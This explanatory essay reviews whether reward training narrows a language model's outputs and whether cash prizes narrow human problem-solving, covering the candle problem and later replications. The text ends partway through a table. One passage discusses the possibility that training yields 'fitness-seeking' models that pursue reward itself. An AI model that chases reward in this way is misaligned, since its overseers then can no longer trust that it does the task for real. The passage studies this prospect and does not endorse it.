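# Does Stronger Optimization Pressure Narrow the Solutions a Trained Policy Considers?

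## The question, and two kinds of pressure

Training a language model for reward usually improves its answers, but it often also makes them more alike, so that someone who asks the model the same question twenty times gets the same answer in twenty wordings. Machine learning researchers call this mode collapse or diversity collapse. Psychologists had already asked a similar question about people, which is whether a cash prize makes them slower to see an unusual solution, as in a well-known experiment with a candle and a box of tacks.

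Research on people and research on models both bear on whether pushing harder for reward makes a problem-solver consider fewer kinds of solution. *Optimization pressure* here means the strength of that push. For a person, it is the size of the incentive, and for a model, it is the amount of reward training and how freely that training lets the model move away from its starting point. *Narrowing* means that a person or model produces fewer distinct solutions, or produces them less evenly.

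The answer matters to anyone who supervises a model by judging its proposals. Suppose an engineer asks a model how to stop a server from running out of memory, and the model proposes restarting the server every night. The engineer can reject the proposal, but cannot compare it with fixing the underlying leak unless somebody suggests that fix. Asking other people may not help, because, as Hou and Tang (2026) point out in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, many people put the same question to the same few models, so a model with one fixed answer narrows what all of them see. They also distinguish a model that has lost the alternatives from one that can still produce them but favours one answer. A better prompt may bring the alternatives back in the second case, but the first requires more training or a different model.

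### How a language model meets reward

A language model processes text in short chunks called tokens. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process defines a probability for each possible answer to a given question. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards, call the rule that assigns these probabilities a *policy*. Drawing an answer from it is *sampling*. Because a policy spreads probability over possible answers, we can ask how wide the spread is.

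Training starts with predicting text, on trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. This produces a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

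*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect questions with good answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model to imitate those answers token by token. This stage does not use a reward.

A *reward* is a number that scores an output. For many qualities, such as tact, nobody knows how to write a program that computes it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people instead compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the scores are r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 percent. The language model then answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make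 high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the one they started with. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model one token at a time towards a set text, whereas RLHF scores a whole response and can also mark a response as one to avoid.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model toward the same goal without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of better and worse answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, with the starting model as the baseline.

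In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for instance by checking the final number in a math problem or running tests on code, so the reward doesn't depend on human taste. When the program checks only the result, a correct answer earns the same reward however the model reached it, so any preference for one route over another must come from something other than the reward.

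The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 family of models as they stood after each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Think" version that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order and writes out a reasoning trace before its final answer. This is the usual order, but the team also applied RLVR directly to the base model. According to Lambert, developers have kept adding stages since 2022, and training for agents that act over many turns is among the latest. Comparing a base model with a finished one therefore shows the combined effects of several kinds of training, only some of which involve reward.

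### An incentive and a training reward

Offering a person twenty dollars for a fast solution acts on a mind that already exists. Knowing about the money may change the person's effort, attention or nerves during the task, but afterwards the person is much the same as before.

Unlike an incentive, which changes how a finished mind works on one task, a training reward changes which mind exists afterwards. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) describes how this happens. The model produces a series of actions, a separate function scores them, and gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to make the well-scored actions more likely next time. The model never receives the reward, so the common comparison with a dog that learns to sit for biscuits is misleading. Ringer instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This eventually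 produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog has ever had a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent reshapes one set of parameters rather than picking among a hundred finished ones, but it correctly shows that reward acts by changing the model itself.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that the resulting agent need not pursue reward at all. Turner answers the objection that selecting for high reward must produce a reward seeker by pointing to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at fitness. The essay covers only policy-gradient methods that train without a model of the environment, but these include the algorithms most used in RLHF.

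A finding about prizes therefore does not carry over to training without further argument. If prizes do make people worse at finding unusual solutions, the natural explanations involve what happens in the person during the task, such as excitement, worry about the money or a tighter focus of attention. A model in training ordinarily has no announced prize to react to. If its answers narrow, the cause has to be how the algorithm shifts probability from some answers to others over many rounds, which could happen without anything like excitement in the system. Equally, thousands of parameter updates may leave a model using mostly one method, but that is no evidence that a bonus would narrow an engineer's choice of methods for an afternoon. The remedies also differ, because withdrawing a prize removes the incentive, whereas a model keeps its trained parameters after the rewards stop.

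Both kinds of pressure can act on people and on models. *Reward-based modulation of task-switching performance* draws on the work of the psychologists Berridge and Robinson, who divide reward in people into three components: the expectation of it, the pleasure of it, and the learning that makes a rewarded act more likely to recur. The learning component closely resembles training. A worker who has learned one routine through years of pay is more like a trained model than a contestant is. Conversely, a user whose prompt promises a tip for a correct answer is offering an incentive to a finished model, since no parameter changes.

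Both pressures could also act on a single system. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses the possibility that training produces a model that pursues reward, or something close to it, because a motive that is useful on many tasks is reinforced by all of them. Any hint in a prompt that a score was at stake would then act as an incentive for a model that earlier rewards had shaped. Redwood Research calls this outcome far from certain, so an argument from the effects of prizes to the effects of training would need evidence that the particular model pursues reward.

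### What "considering a solution" can mean

In most research on decisions, people choose from a list of options they are given. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, object that people rarely get such a list in everyday life. Someone who has missed a train, for example, has to think of ways to spend the time before the next one. They define an option as the representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. It need not be feasible (one can plan to visit a museum that turns out to be closed), and the person need not be conscious of considering it. Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them*, likewise describe two steps. A few candidates come to mind, and the person then chooses among them, relying on a different form of value at each step. A person could therefore choose well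 among the options that came to mind even if all of them were poor.

For a language model, "consider" can mean at least four things, and a small puzzle shows how they differ. The task is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, using each once. One solution is 4 × 7 − (9 − 5), and another is 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

In the simplest sense, a policy considers a solution if it produces that solution unprompted. Someone can test for this by posing the puzzle a hundred times and checking whether 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 appears among the replies. Supervisors depend most on this sense, because they cannot ask for an alternative they don't know exists.

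A model may also produce, when asked, a solution it never volunteers. The request can be general ("give another way") or contain a clue that rules out all but one solution. Hou and Tang use such clues and interpret success cautiously. Because a clue also makes the problem easier, success shows only that the model can reach the solution with that help, not that the solution played any part in its reply to the original question.

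The ability to finish a solution once it is started is different again. To test it, the experimenter writes the opening, say "4 × 9", and leaves the rest to the model. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, call starting down a route *access* and completing it *execution*. The chance of solving a problem by a given route is the product of the two probabilities. If a model opens with 4 × 9 in 2 percent of its attempts and completes half of those, the route yields a solution in 1 percent of attempts. Nearly all of the shortfall is in access, though the low success rate looks like inability. Zhou and Li separate the completion rate after an opening the experimenter supplies from the rate after an opening the model chose, because the two may differ.

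Finally, a model might consider a solution internally and drop it before answering. Sampling cannot settle whether this happens, because a model that compared six methods internally and always reported the best would give the same output as a model that considered only that one. Reasoning traces are limited evidence, since what a model writes need not match the computation behind its answer. Claims about narrowing in language models are therefore mostly about which solutions the models produce, start or finish, and they leave open whether the models consider fewer solutions internally.

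### Entropy, coverage and pass@k

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over its options. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on variety in language model output, mentions that ecologists use the same idea to quantify biodiversity. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all options. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that uses four methods a quarter of the time each has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. If it uses one method 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats, although all four methods still occur.

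*Solution coverage* is the share of all valid solutions to a problem that appear at least once in a set of samples. Suppose a puzzle has five solutions and a model makes ten attempts, of which six give solution A, two give solution B and two are wrong. Coverage is 2/5, or 40 percent. It would still be 40 percent if B had appeared only once, because coverage doesn't depend on how often each solution appears. Coverage never falls as samples are added, so a fair comparison between two policies needs the same number of samples from each. Measuring coverage also requires a complete list of solutions, which in practice restricts it to puzzles that a computer can solve exhaustively.

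*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the formula in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) for a single problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, ten attempts contain at least one success about 65 percent of the time. Researchers do not know p, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimate with Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that it assumes independent samples.

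Pass@k is an indirect measure of variety. On a single problem, it depends only on p, the probability that one sample is correct, so a model that gives the same correct answer every time scores a perfect 1. The average over many problems is more informative. If training raises p on some problems and lowers it to nearly zero on others, the average can rise at k = 1 and fall at large k.

### Fewer mistakes also look like less variety

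Wrong answers add variety to a model's outputs, and reward training removes them. Suppose a model attempts one problem ten times. Before training, four attempts are correct, two by each of two methods, and the other six are different mistakes, so there are eight distinct outputs. After training, all ten are correct, five by each method, and the count has dropped to two without losing anything useful. If all ten had used the same method, the count would have dropped to one. A measure of variety across all outputs would give nearly the same result in both cases, even though the model loses a correct method only in the second.

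Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, note that random tokens are as diverse as text can be, but useless. They propose measuring the share of samples that are both valid and different in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measure variety once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. The gap between the two reflects the variety of the errors, while a fall in variety among correct outputs is actual narrowing.

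These two corrections can give opposite results for the same model. For example, a model might answer correctly twice in ten attempts, using a different method each time. After training, it answers correctly all ten times, using one method eight times and two others once each. The number of distinct valid answers per ten attempts has risen from two to three, but the share of pairs of correct answers that differ has fallen from all of them to 17 of 45. A user who draws ten answers now sees one more method than before, but two correct answers drawn at random will probably use the same method.

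Results also depend on what counts as one solution. Zhou and Li count arithmetic expressions, treating those that differ only in the order of terms as the same. Karouzos and colleagues remove the reasoning trace and compare what is left, so they miss any change of method that shows only in the trace.

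## The candle problem with a cash prize

The best-known experiment on prizes and insight used a puzzle with essentially one good solution. It recorded whether people found that solution and how long they took, not how many solutions they produced. In Zhou and Li's terms for language models, the puzzle tests access much more than execution, because anyone who thinks of the solution can easily carry it out.

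The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker devised the candle problem. The solver gets a candle, a box of tacks and some matches, and has to attach the candle to a wall so that it burns properly and drips no wax on the table or floor. Behavioral Scientist's *How Incentives Hinder Innovation*, an extract from a book by John Kounios and Mark Beeman, describes two approaches that fail. Melting one side of the candle to stick it to the wall fails because the candle is too heavy, and pushing a tack through the candle makes the wax crumble. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it.

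Duncker was studying *functional fixedness*, the failure to see that an object can serve a purpose other than its usual one. A box full of tacks looks like a container, so people don't think to use it as a shelf. Researchers measure the effect by comparing performance on this task with performance on an easier version in which the box starts out empty (German and Defeyter, 2000, *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*). The objects and the solution are the same in both versions, so any difference in performance comes from how people see the box.

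In an experiment summarized by the research database SciSpace, participants explored the objects by touch, so the experimenter could count each contact with the box. They solved the problem when they touched the box, and the touch that led to the solution was usually accidental. People therefore do not seem to work out that they need a shelf and then look for one.

### Glucksberg's experiment

In 1962 the psychologist Sam Glucksberg tested whether money makes functional fixedness worse. *Incentives and creativity in groups* (Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik, 2014) describes the design. The participants, all men, received the tacks either in the box or beside it. In each version, one group worked without a prize, while the other competed for $5 for anyone in the fastest quarter and $20 for the fastest. Anyone without a solution after 15 minutes counted as a failure.

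Join the Future's *Merit pay and the candle problem*, a blog post on teachers' pay, gives the average times of those who solved the problem. In the easy version, with the tacks beside the box, they took 4.99 minutes without a prize and 3.67 minutes with one. In the hard version, with the tacks in the box, they took about seven and a half minutes without a prize and about eleven with one. According to Behavioral Scientist, the prize also raised the number of people who solved the easy version and lowered the number who solved the hard one.

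The main finding is that the prize sped people up when the box was empty and slowed them down when it was full, a reversal that statisticians call an interaction. If the prize had only made people try harder, it should have helped with both versions, and if it had only made them nervous, it should have hurt with both.

However, the finding is weaker for the easy version. In a follow-up paper, whose opening appears on SciSpace, Glucksberg wrote that high motivation impaired performance on the hard version but only "tended to facilitate" it on the easy one.

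### Why a prize might hide the box

Glucksberg took his explanation from the drive theory of the psychologist Kenneth Spence. According to this theory, a situation calls up several possible responses, and past experience makes some stronger than others. Spence called this ranking the habit hierarchy. For a box full of tacks, treating it as a container is the strongest response, and using it as a shelf is much weaker.

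*Drive* is a person's general level of motivation, which a cash prize should raise. In Spence's theory, drive multiplies the strength of every response by the same factor, which widens the gaps between them. If the container response has a strength of 2 and the shelf response a strength of 1, doubling the drive raises them to 4 and 2, so the gap grows from 1 to 2. Suppose the gap determines the chance of the stronger response through the formula that reward models use for preferences. The chance of treating the box as a container then rises from 73 to 88 percent, and the chance of treating it as a shelf falls from 27 to 12 percent. The numbers and formula are only illustrative, but they show how extra motivation could make a person less likely to use an unusual idea, even with no loss of ability.

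The same multiplication helps when the strongest response is the right one. When the box is empty, its use as a container is less prominent and its use as a shelf ranks higher. *Penger og kreativitet* ("Money and creativity"; Tendeland, 2014) quotes Glucksberg's prediction that high drive should slow problem solving when the correct habit ranks low and speed it up when the correct habit is dominant. Glucksberg therefore derived the reversal from the theory in advance.

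On this account, a prize narrows a person's responses by making them less evenly likely, without changing which responses are possible.

Glucksberg recognized that total solution time is an imprecise test of the idea. It includes both the time a person takes to see that the candle needs a support and the time from then until the person uses the box, and only the second reflects functional fixedness. For the follow-up, Glucksberg built a new problem with two separate stages. In the first, people had to understand what the problem required, with little competition from other responses. In the second, they had to use a familiar object in an unfamiliar way, with either strong or weak competition from other responses.

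Drive made no difference to how quickly people understood the problem. It strengthened functional fixedness when competition was strong and had no effect when competition was weak. These results fit the theory well, because the harm appeared only at the stage where a wrong response could interfere. They add no evidence that motivation speeds up the easy case. Glucksberg's explanation was that extra drive can do little to speed up a correct response that is already dominant and quick to carry out.

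Other experiments on the candle problem suggest that receiving something pleasant has a different effect from competing for it. According to SciSpace's summary, people did better after watching a few minutes of a comedy film or receiving a small bag of candy. Physical exercise, which the experimenters used to raise arousal without changing mood, brought no comparable improvement. The candy was a gift that did not depend on performance, so this result does not contradict Glucksberg's, but it does mean that "reward" is too broad a word for what slowed people down in 1962.

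### Breaking a mental set

If a prize strengthens whatever response is already dominant, it should also make a recently learned method harder to abandon. McGraw and McCullers tested this in 1979 with water-jar problems, in which the solver measures out a set amount using jars of known sizes. The same method solved the first nine problems, but the tenth required a different one. Participants who could earn money took longer on the tenth than unpaid participants did.

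Wieth (2005), in *The Influence of Motivation on Cognitive Mechanisms Involved in Problem Solving*, gives a good reason to doubt that this shows a stronger mental set. Payment depended on correct answers, and a bonus for getting all ten right tripled the maximum payment. The experimenters also told participants that time was not crucial, but then measured their performance by time. A paid participant with nine correct answers had a strong reason to check the tenth carefully, and would have taken longer even without an old habit to overcome.

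### The Bergen repetition

Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik ran the candle problem again at the University of Bergen in 2012 and 2013 to find out whether prizes also hurt people who work in pairs. They tested both pairs and individuals, and included women as well as men. Everyone received 100 Norwegian kroner (about $17) for coming. In the prize groups, the fastest participant won 1,000 kroner (about $167), and second and third place won 200 kroner each. In the pair sessions, each member of a winning pair received the full amount. The top prize was worth about as much as Glucksberg's, since $20 in 1962 bought about as much as $150 in 2012. The groups without a prize knew that the experimenters were timing them, and everyone had 15 minutes.

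Among people working alone, 77 percent of the 40 offered no prize solved the problem, compared with 72 percent of the 39 offered one. Those who succeeded took an average of 5.38 minutes without a prize and 6.45 minutes with one. Both differences are in the same direction as Glucksberg's, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.49 for success and p = 0.26 for time). Ramm and colleagues conclude that they could not reproduce the 1962 result.

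With this sample, the study could rule out only a large effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent range for the prize's effect on the success rate, from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of 13. For solution time, the range is from 0.9 minutes faster to 3.0 minutes slower, so the data are compatible with a slowdown of one or two minutes, which would matter in practice. To have an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result, the prize would have had to lower the success rate by nearly 30 points or slow the solvers by nearly three minutes.

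Glucksberg's slowdown of about three and a half minutes lies just outside the range for time. But that range includes only people who solved the problem, and a prize that stopped slow solvers from finishing would lower the average time of those who remained. If every failure counts as the full 15 minutes, the averages become 7.5 minutes without a prize and 8.9 with one, and the range runs from 1.0 minute faster to 3.6 minutes slower with the prize. On that measure, the Bergen data do not clearly exclude an effect as large as Glucksberg's.

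Including women does not explain the weaker result in any simple way. Glucksberg had studied only men, and among the men in the later study the prize made little difference: 86 percent succeeded without it, in 5.78 minutes, and 82 percent with it, in 6.18 minutes. Women took 6.72 minutes with a prize and 4.81 without one, a difference short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09). These subgroups are small, and the prize's effect did not differ significantly between men and women.

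A more serious limitation is that the Bergen team ran only the version with the tacks in the box. They could test whether a prize hurts performance on the insight problem, but not whether the effect reverses when the box is empty, the finding that made the 1962 result striking. Without this easier version, it is also hard to know whether the prize motivated anyone. If the prize had sped people up when the box was empty, the weak result with a full box would be stronger evidence against Glucksberg.

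The match packaging may have differed too. Ramm and colleagues used a matchbox because they had trouble finding matchbooks, which they say Glucksberg used. A matchbox can also hold up a candle, so it offers a second way to solve the problem. However, both Tendeland and Behavioral Scientist say Glucksberg's participants had a matchbox, in which case both studies used one.

The pairs did much better than the individuals. All 25 pairs solved the problem, in an average of 3.41 minutes without a prize (10 pairs) and 2.97 minutes with one (15 pairs). Because every pair succeeded, their success rate could not show any benefit from the prize, and the difference in time was not significant.

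Pairs would have some advantage even if the partners worked independently, because either one could hit on the idea. Three quarters of the individuals succeeded, so by the pass@k formula about 94 percent of such pairs would succeed. All of the real pairs succeeded, which could easily be luck, but their speed is harder to explain that way. The researchers formed artificial pairs from people who had worked alone and credited each pair with its faster member's time. These pairs took 4.36 minutes on average, against 3.15 for the real ones, and only 3 of 1,000 simulated sessions were as fast as the real session. Working with another person seems to have helped people find the unusual use of the box, whether or not they could win money.

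Tendeland, also at Bergen, followed up with a different insight problem and a prize of 1,500 kroner. Participants had to connect nine dots arranged in a square with as few straight, connected lines as possible. The best solution uses three lines and requires going beyond the square. Overall, participants with and without a prize did equally well, but among those who found the three-line solution, the prize had a clear negative effect. That comparison is hard to interpret because the prize may have influenced who found the solution.

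### Incentives that helped with insight problems

Mareike Wieth and Bruce Burns obtained the opposite of Glucksberg's result with much larger samples. Wieth's dissertation reports four experiments with 837 students at Michigan State University. Each student worked on both insight problems and *incremental* problems, which can be solved in a series of steps. One incremental problem was to find the ages of Ann and her son, given that she is twice as old as he is and was three times as old ten years ago. One insight problem was to find when water lilies covered half of a lake, given that they double in area every day and cover the whole lake on day 60. The answer is day 59, but many people start to calculate.

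The incentive was permission to leave early after solving four problems correctly. Students had a fixed time for each problem, six minutes in the first two experiments and four in the others, and could not move on early even if they had handed in an answer. This kept students with the incentive from skipping hard problems to look for easy ones. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved, with separate rows for the two problem sets in Experiment 1b.

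| Experiment | Students | Incremental, no incentive | Incremental, incentive | Insight, no incentive | Insight, incentive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1a | 223 | 75 | 84 | 47 | 58 |
| 1b, set 1 | 102 | 47 | 61 | 51 | 56 |
| 1b, set 2 | 104 | 74 | 80 | 46 | 64 |
| 2a | 208 | 51 | 63 | 52 | 61 |
| 2b | 200 | 44 | 61 | 55 | 63 |

The incentive raised scores in every row for both kinds of problem, and the overall benefit was significant in all four experiments. The effect did not differ significantly between insight and incremental problems in any of them. Combined, the results show a gain of about 10 percentage points on insight problems, with a rough 95 percent range of 5 to 15. A strong effect against insight would have been visible in samples of this size.

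In the first two experiments, students with the incentive also saw a board showing who had solved each problem, so the feedback might have motivated them. Wieth removed the board in Experiments 2a and 2b, and the incentive still helped. It did not slow students down. They spent about 146 seconds on an insight problem without the incentive, and 145 and 152 seconds with it in the two experiments. Students with the incentive remembered more of the problems in a surprise test afterwards, which Wieth takes as a sign that they had processed them more deeply.

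In *Rewarding Multitasking*, Wieth and Burns (2014) summarize their 2006 article as showing the same benefit for both types of problem. They then tested 320 more students, half of whom had to listen for a target tone while they worked. The incentive improved problem solving only for students without the tone task. It led students with the tone task to remember more irrelevant details of the problems. Wieth and Burns suggest that an incentive works by drawing spare attention to the rewarded task, so it cannot help a person who has none to spare.

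In *Motivation in Insight versus Incremental Problem Solving*, Wieth and Burns (2000) measured students' existing motivation instead of supplying it. They asked 292 students before the task how interesting they expected it to be. Students who expected it to be more interesting tended to do better on incremental problems, with correlations of about 0.25, but expected interest had no relation to performance on insight problems. This fits neither a harmful nor a helpful effect of motivation on insight. However, only 16 percent of the students solved the insight problem in each set, which left little variation to explain.

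### Paying for speed and paying for correct answers

Wieth attributes the conflict with Glucksberg's results to a difference in what the incentives rewarded. Glucksberg paid for speed, which made it sensible to try the obvious approach immediately, since it works on most problems. Glucksberg's participants did not know it would fail on theirs. Wieth's students were rewarded for a correct answer regardless of speed, so they had no reason to rush into the obvious approach.

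On this view, a person who fixes on the obvious approach is making a reasonable bet. In Glucksberg's account, high drive makes the unusual idea less likely to come to mind at all. If people are betting, telling them that the obvious approach will fail, or paying them for correct answers, should remove the harm. If high drive itself suppresses the unusual idea, any strong incentive could do harm, whatever it rewards.

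Other results suggest that speed doesn't explain everything. The Bergen prizes also went to the fastest, yet they had no clear effect. In *Performance Incentives, Divergent Thinking Training, and Creative Problem Solving*, Huo (2020) studied piece-rate pay, which rises with output. Among people without training in divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas, piece rates led to worse performance on insight problems than a flat wage. Among people on piece rates, those with the training did better than those without it. Huo's findings are the best recent support for the idea that pay can narrow thinking, and they also suggest that practice in producing alternatives counteracts this narrowing.

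The experiments also differ in other ways. Wieth offered permission to leave early as the reward and deliberately avoided money, and none of the Michigan problems was the candle problem. A clean test would give everyone the candle problem in both versions, and pay some participants for speed and others for a correct solution. It would also need several hundred people, since the 79 in Bergen were too few to settle even the simpler comparison.

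This evidence contradicts the popular version of the 1962 claim, that money makes people worse at creative problems. According to Wieth, a review of 74 experiments on incentives and many kinds of performance found that incentives most often had no effect. In Wieth's own experiments, an incentive improved insight. It is still plausible that a prize for speed can slow people down when a familiar but wrong idea dominates the problem. This more limited claim rests mainly on Glucksberg's own two experiments, and the Bergen results suggest that the effect, if real, is probably smaller than Glucksberg reported. All these studies used modest rewards, far below the months of living costs that other experimenters have offered.

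Even Glucksberg's result is only indirect evidence of narrowing. A person who took eleven minutes may have tried one bad idea repeatedly, or may have tried six different ones before noticing the box. The times and success rates don't distinguish these cases. Wieth proposes asking people to think aloud while they work, which would show how many approaches they consider with and without an incentive. But Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found in 1993 that thinking aloud impairs performance on insight problems, so the method could change the process it is meant to record.

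## Very large rewards, and pay for discovering a rule

The candle experiments offered top prizes worth less than $200. Two old ideas in psychology suggest that a much larger reward might do more harm.

In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained animals to tell the safe parts of a cage from parts that gave an electric shock. The animals learned fastest when the shocks were of medium strength. Psychologists generalized this into the Yerkes–Dodson law, under which performance rises with arousal up to a peak and then falls. If pay raises arousal, a big enough bonus should push people past the peak.

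The law does not explain the fall. In 1959 J. A. Easterbrook proposed that strong motivation narrows attention. Narrower attention should hurt insight in particular, because the solution often depends on something a person has barely noticed, such as the box that holds the tacks in the candle problem.

High pay can also hurt performance without any narrowing. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, a 2005 working paper by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, mentions two ways. Pressure can make people consciously control movements they normally make automatically, as when a basketball player thinks about how to throw. The money can also distract them. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence of narrowing unless high pay hurts performance more on tasks that need a new idea than on tasks that need only memory or a steady hand.

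### Six games in rural India

Ariely and colleagues ran their main experiment in a rural Indian town in late 2002, where they could afford very large rewards. They randomly assigned 87 participants to three groups, and each participant played six games. A "very good" score in a game earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group, and a "good" score earned half as much. Average spending per person in rural India was 495 rupees a month, so someone in the 400-rupee group could win almost five months' spending in one session.

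Only one game, Packing Quarters, needed a new idea. Players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. Eight go in easily, but the ninth fits only if the player arranges all nine in a particular way. The other games tested memory or motor skill. The table gives the percentage of players who reached the "very good" level.

| Game | What the player does | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
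|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Packing Quarters | Find an arrangement for nine pieces | 25 | 33 | 0 |
| Simon | Repeat a sequence of lights | 32 | 17 | 3 |
| Recall | Repeat the last three digits heard | 43 | 37 | 21 |
| Labyrinth | Tilt a board to steer a ball past holes | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Dart Ball | Throw balls at a target | 11 | 23 | 7 |
| Roll-Up | Move a ball using two rods | 21 | 20 | 3 |

Over all six games, players won 35 percent of the available money in the low-pay group, 37 percent in the middle group and 20 percent in the high-pay group.

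The Packing Quarters result looks like narrowing. Even with four minutes, only 3 of the 29 players in the highest-pay group fitted the ninth piece, compared with 21 of the 58 others. But the highest pay also hurt players at repeating lights, where they already knew what to do. Ariely and colleagues had expected that high pay would not hurt performance in the two memory games, but they found no significant difference between games in the effect of pay. Each group had about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed some extra harm to performance in Packing Quarters. Still, ordinary choking under pressure is enough to explain the results.

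The pattern also had exceptions. Measured by earnings, the group offered the highest pay did significantly worse than the other two groups combined in only three games: Simon, Labyrinth and Packing Quarters. In Dart Ball, slightly more players reached at least the "good" level with the highest pay (38 percent) than with lower pay (33 percent). In Labyrinth, most of the drop came between low and medium pay, before the rewards became very large.

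A second experiment, with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared mental and physical work. In one task, students searched grids of 12 numbers for two that add up to 10. In the other, they pressed two keys alternately. They did each task for up to $30 and again for up to $300. The higher pay improved their key-pressing and worsened their performance on the grids. Searching a grid takes concentration, but the method is obvious from the start, so higher pay again did harm on a task that required no new idea. The abstract of the 2009 journal version mentions "some important exceptions" to the harm from very high rewards, and key-pressing is the clearest.

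These experiments only partly support the inverted U. Performance fell at very high pay, but in India the tenfold increase from low to medium pay did not improve it overall. Ariely and colleagues suggest that even the low pay was enough to get people to do their best, and that performance on the memory games may peak at a higher level of pay than on the other games, though still below the top pay. Both explanations are possible, but if the peak can be at any level of pay, the law fits almost any result.

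### A month's income for a correct answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered similarly large rewards for reasoning problems. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi. Every student first answered two questions with no bonus at stake, then two questions of another kind for a possible bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings ($1.30 or $130), assigned at random by session. The larger bonus exceeded the students' median monthly income.

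People often get these questions wrong in predictable ways. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10. Other questions tested whether people consider how rare a disease is when they interpret a medical test, which cards they would turn over to check a rule, and whether an arbitrary number influences their estimates.

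Students offered the large bonus spent 39 percent longer on the questions than those offered the small one, so they noticed the money and tried harder, but their answers hardly improved. Only the questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem, showed a significant change, with the share of correct answers rising from 38 to 48 percent. For the abstract versions of the disease and card problems, the data rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points.

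Spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one more correct answer in a hundred. Enke and colleagues conclude that solving such problems depends on finding "the right way of looking at the problem", which effort does not easily provide.

The bat-and-ball result fits poorly with the idea that motivation narrows thinking. Like the full-box version of Glucksberg's candle problem, the question prompts a strong wrong response that competes with the right one. If high stakes fixed people's attention on that response, more students should have answered 10, but fewer did. However, they had plenty of time and could easily check the tempting answer, since a ball at 10 shillings means a bat at 110 and a total of 120.

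It is unclear why large rewards hurt performance in India but not in Nairobi. Relative to living costs, the Indian players could win several times as much as the Nairobi students, and they had strict limits on time or attempts. The Nairobi students had up to 100 minutes for the session, and none used all of it.

### Finding a rule and following one

People also make discoveries gradually, by guessing at a pattern, checking the guess and revising it. In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (2025), Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues tested whether pay helps people do this, using a task that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins introduced in 1961.

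The task uses eight cards, each showing a square or a triangle that is large or small and black or white. The experimenter divides the cards into two groups of four, A and B, without revealing the rule. Participants see one card at a time, guess its group and learn whether they were right. After a fixed number of these trials, they sort each card once as a test.

There are 70 ways to divide the cards, and they fall into six types:

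- Type I depends on one feature. For example, all the large cards are in group A.
- Type II depends on two features. For example, the black triangles and white squares are in group A, whatever their size.
- Types III, IV and V depend on all three features, and people can describe them as a rule with exceptions. For example, group A contains the large cards, except that the small black triangle replaces the large white square.
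- Type VI has no simple rule based on features, so people have to memorize where each card goes.

People find Type I the easiest to learn and Type VI the hardest. Memorizing all eight cards would work for every type, but people usually look for a rule.

Pay could help if it led people to keep several possible rules in mind, or to memorize the cards. It could also hurt performance by narrowing attention. Someone who attended to only one feature could still learn a Type I rule but not the others, so if pay narrows attention, it should worsen performance on the harder types.

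Osborn Popp and colleagues ran five rule-learning experiments with online participants in the United States. The table shows how much participants could earn for a perfect test score at the lowest and highest pay levels.

| Experiment | Participants | Rule types | Learning trials | Lowest pay | Highest pay |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 418 | All six | 16 | 6.25% chance of $10 | Certain $10 |
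| 2 | 97 | II, IV | 32 | 6.25% chance of $10 | Certain $10 |
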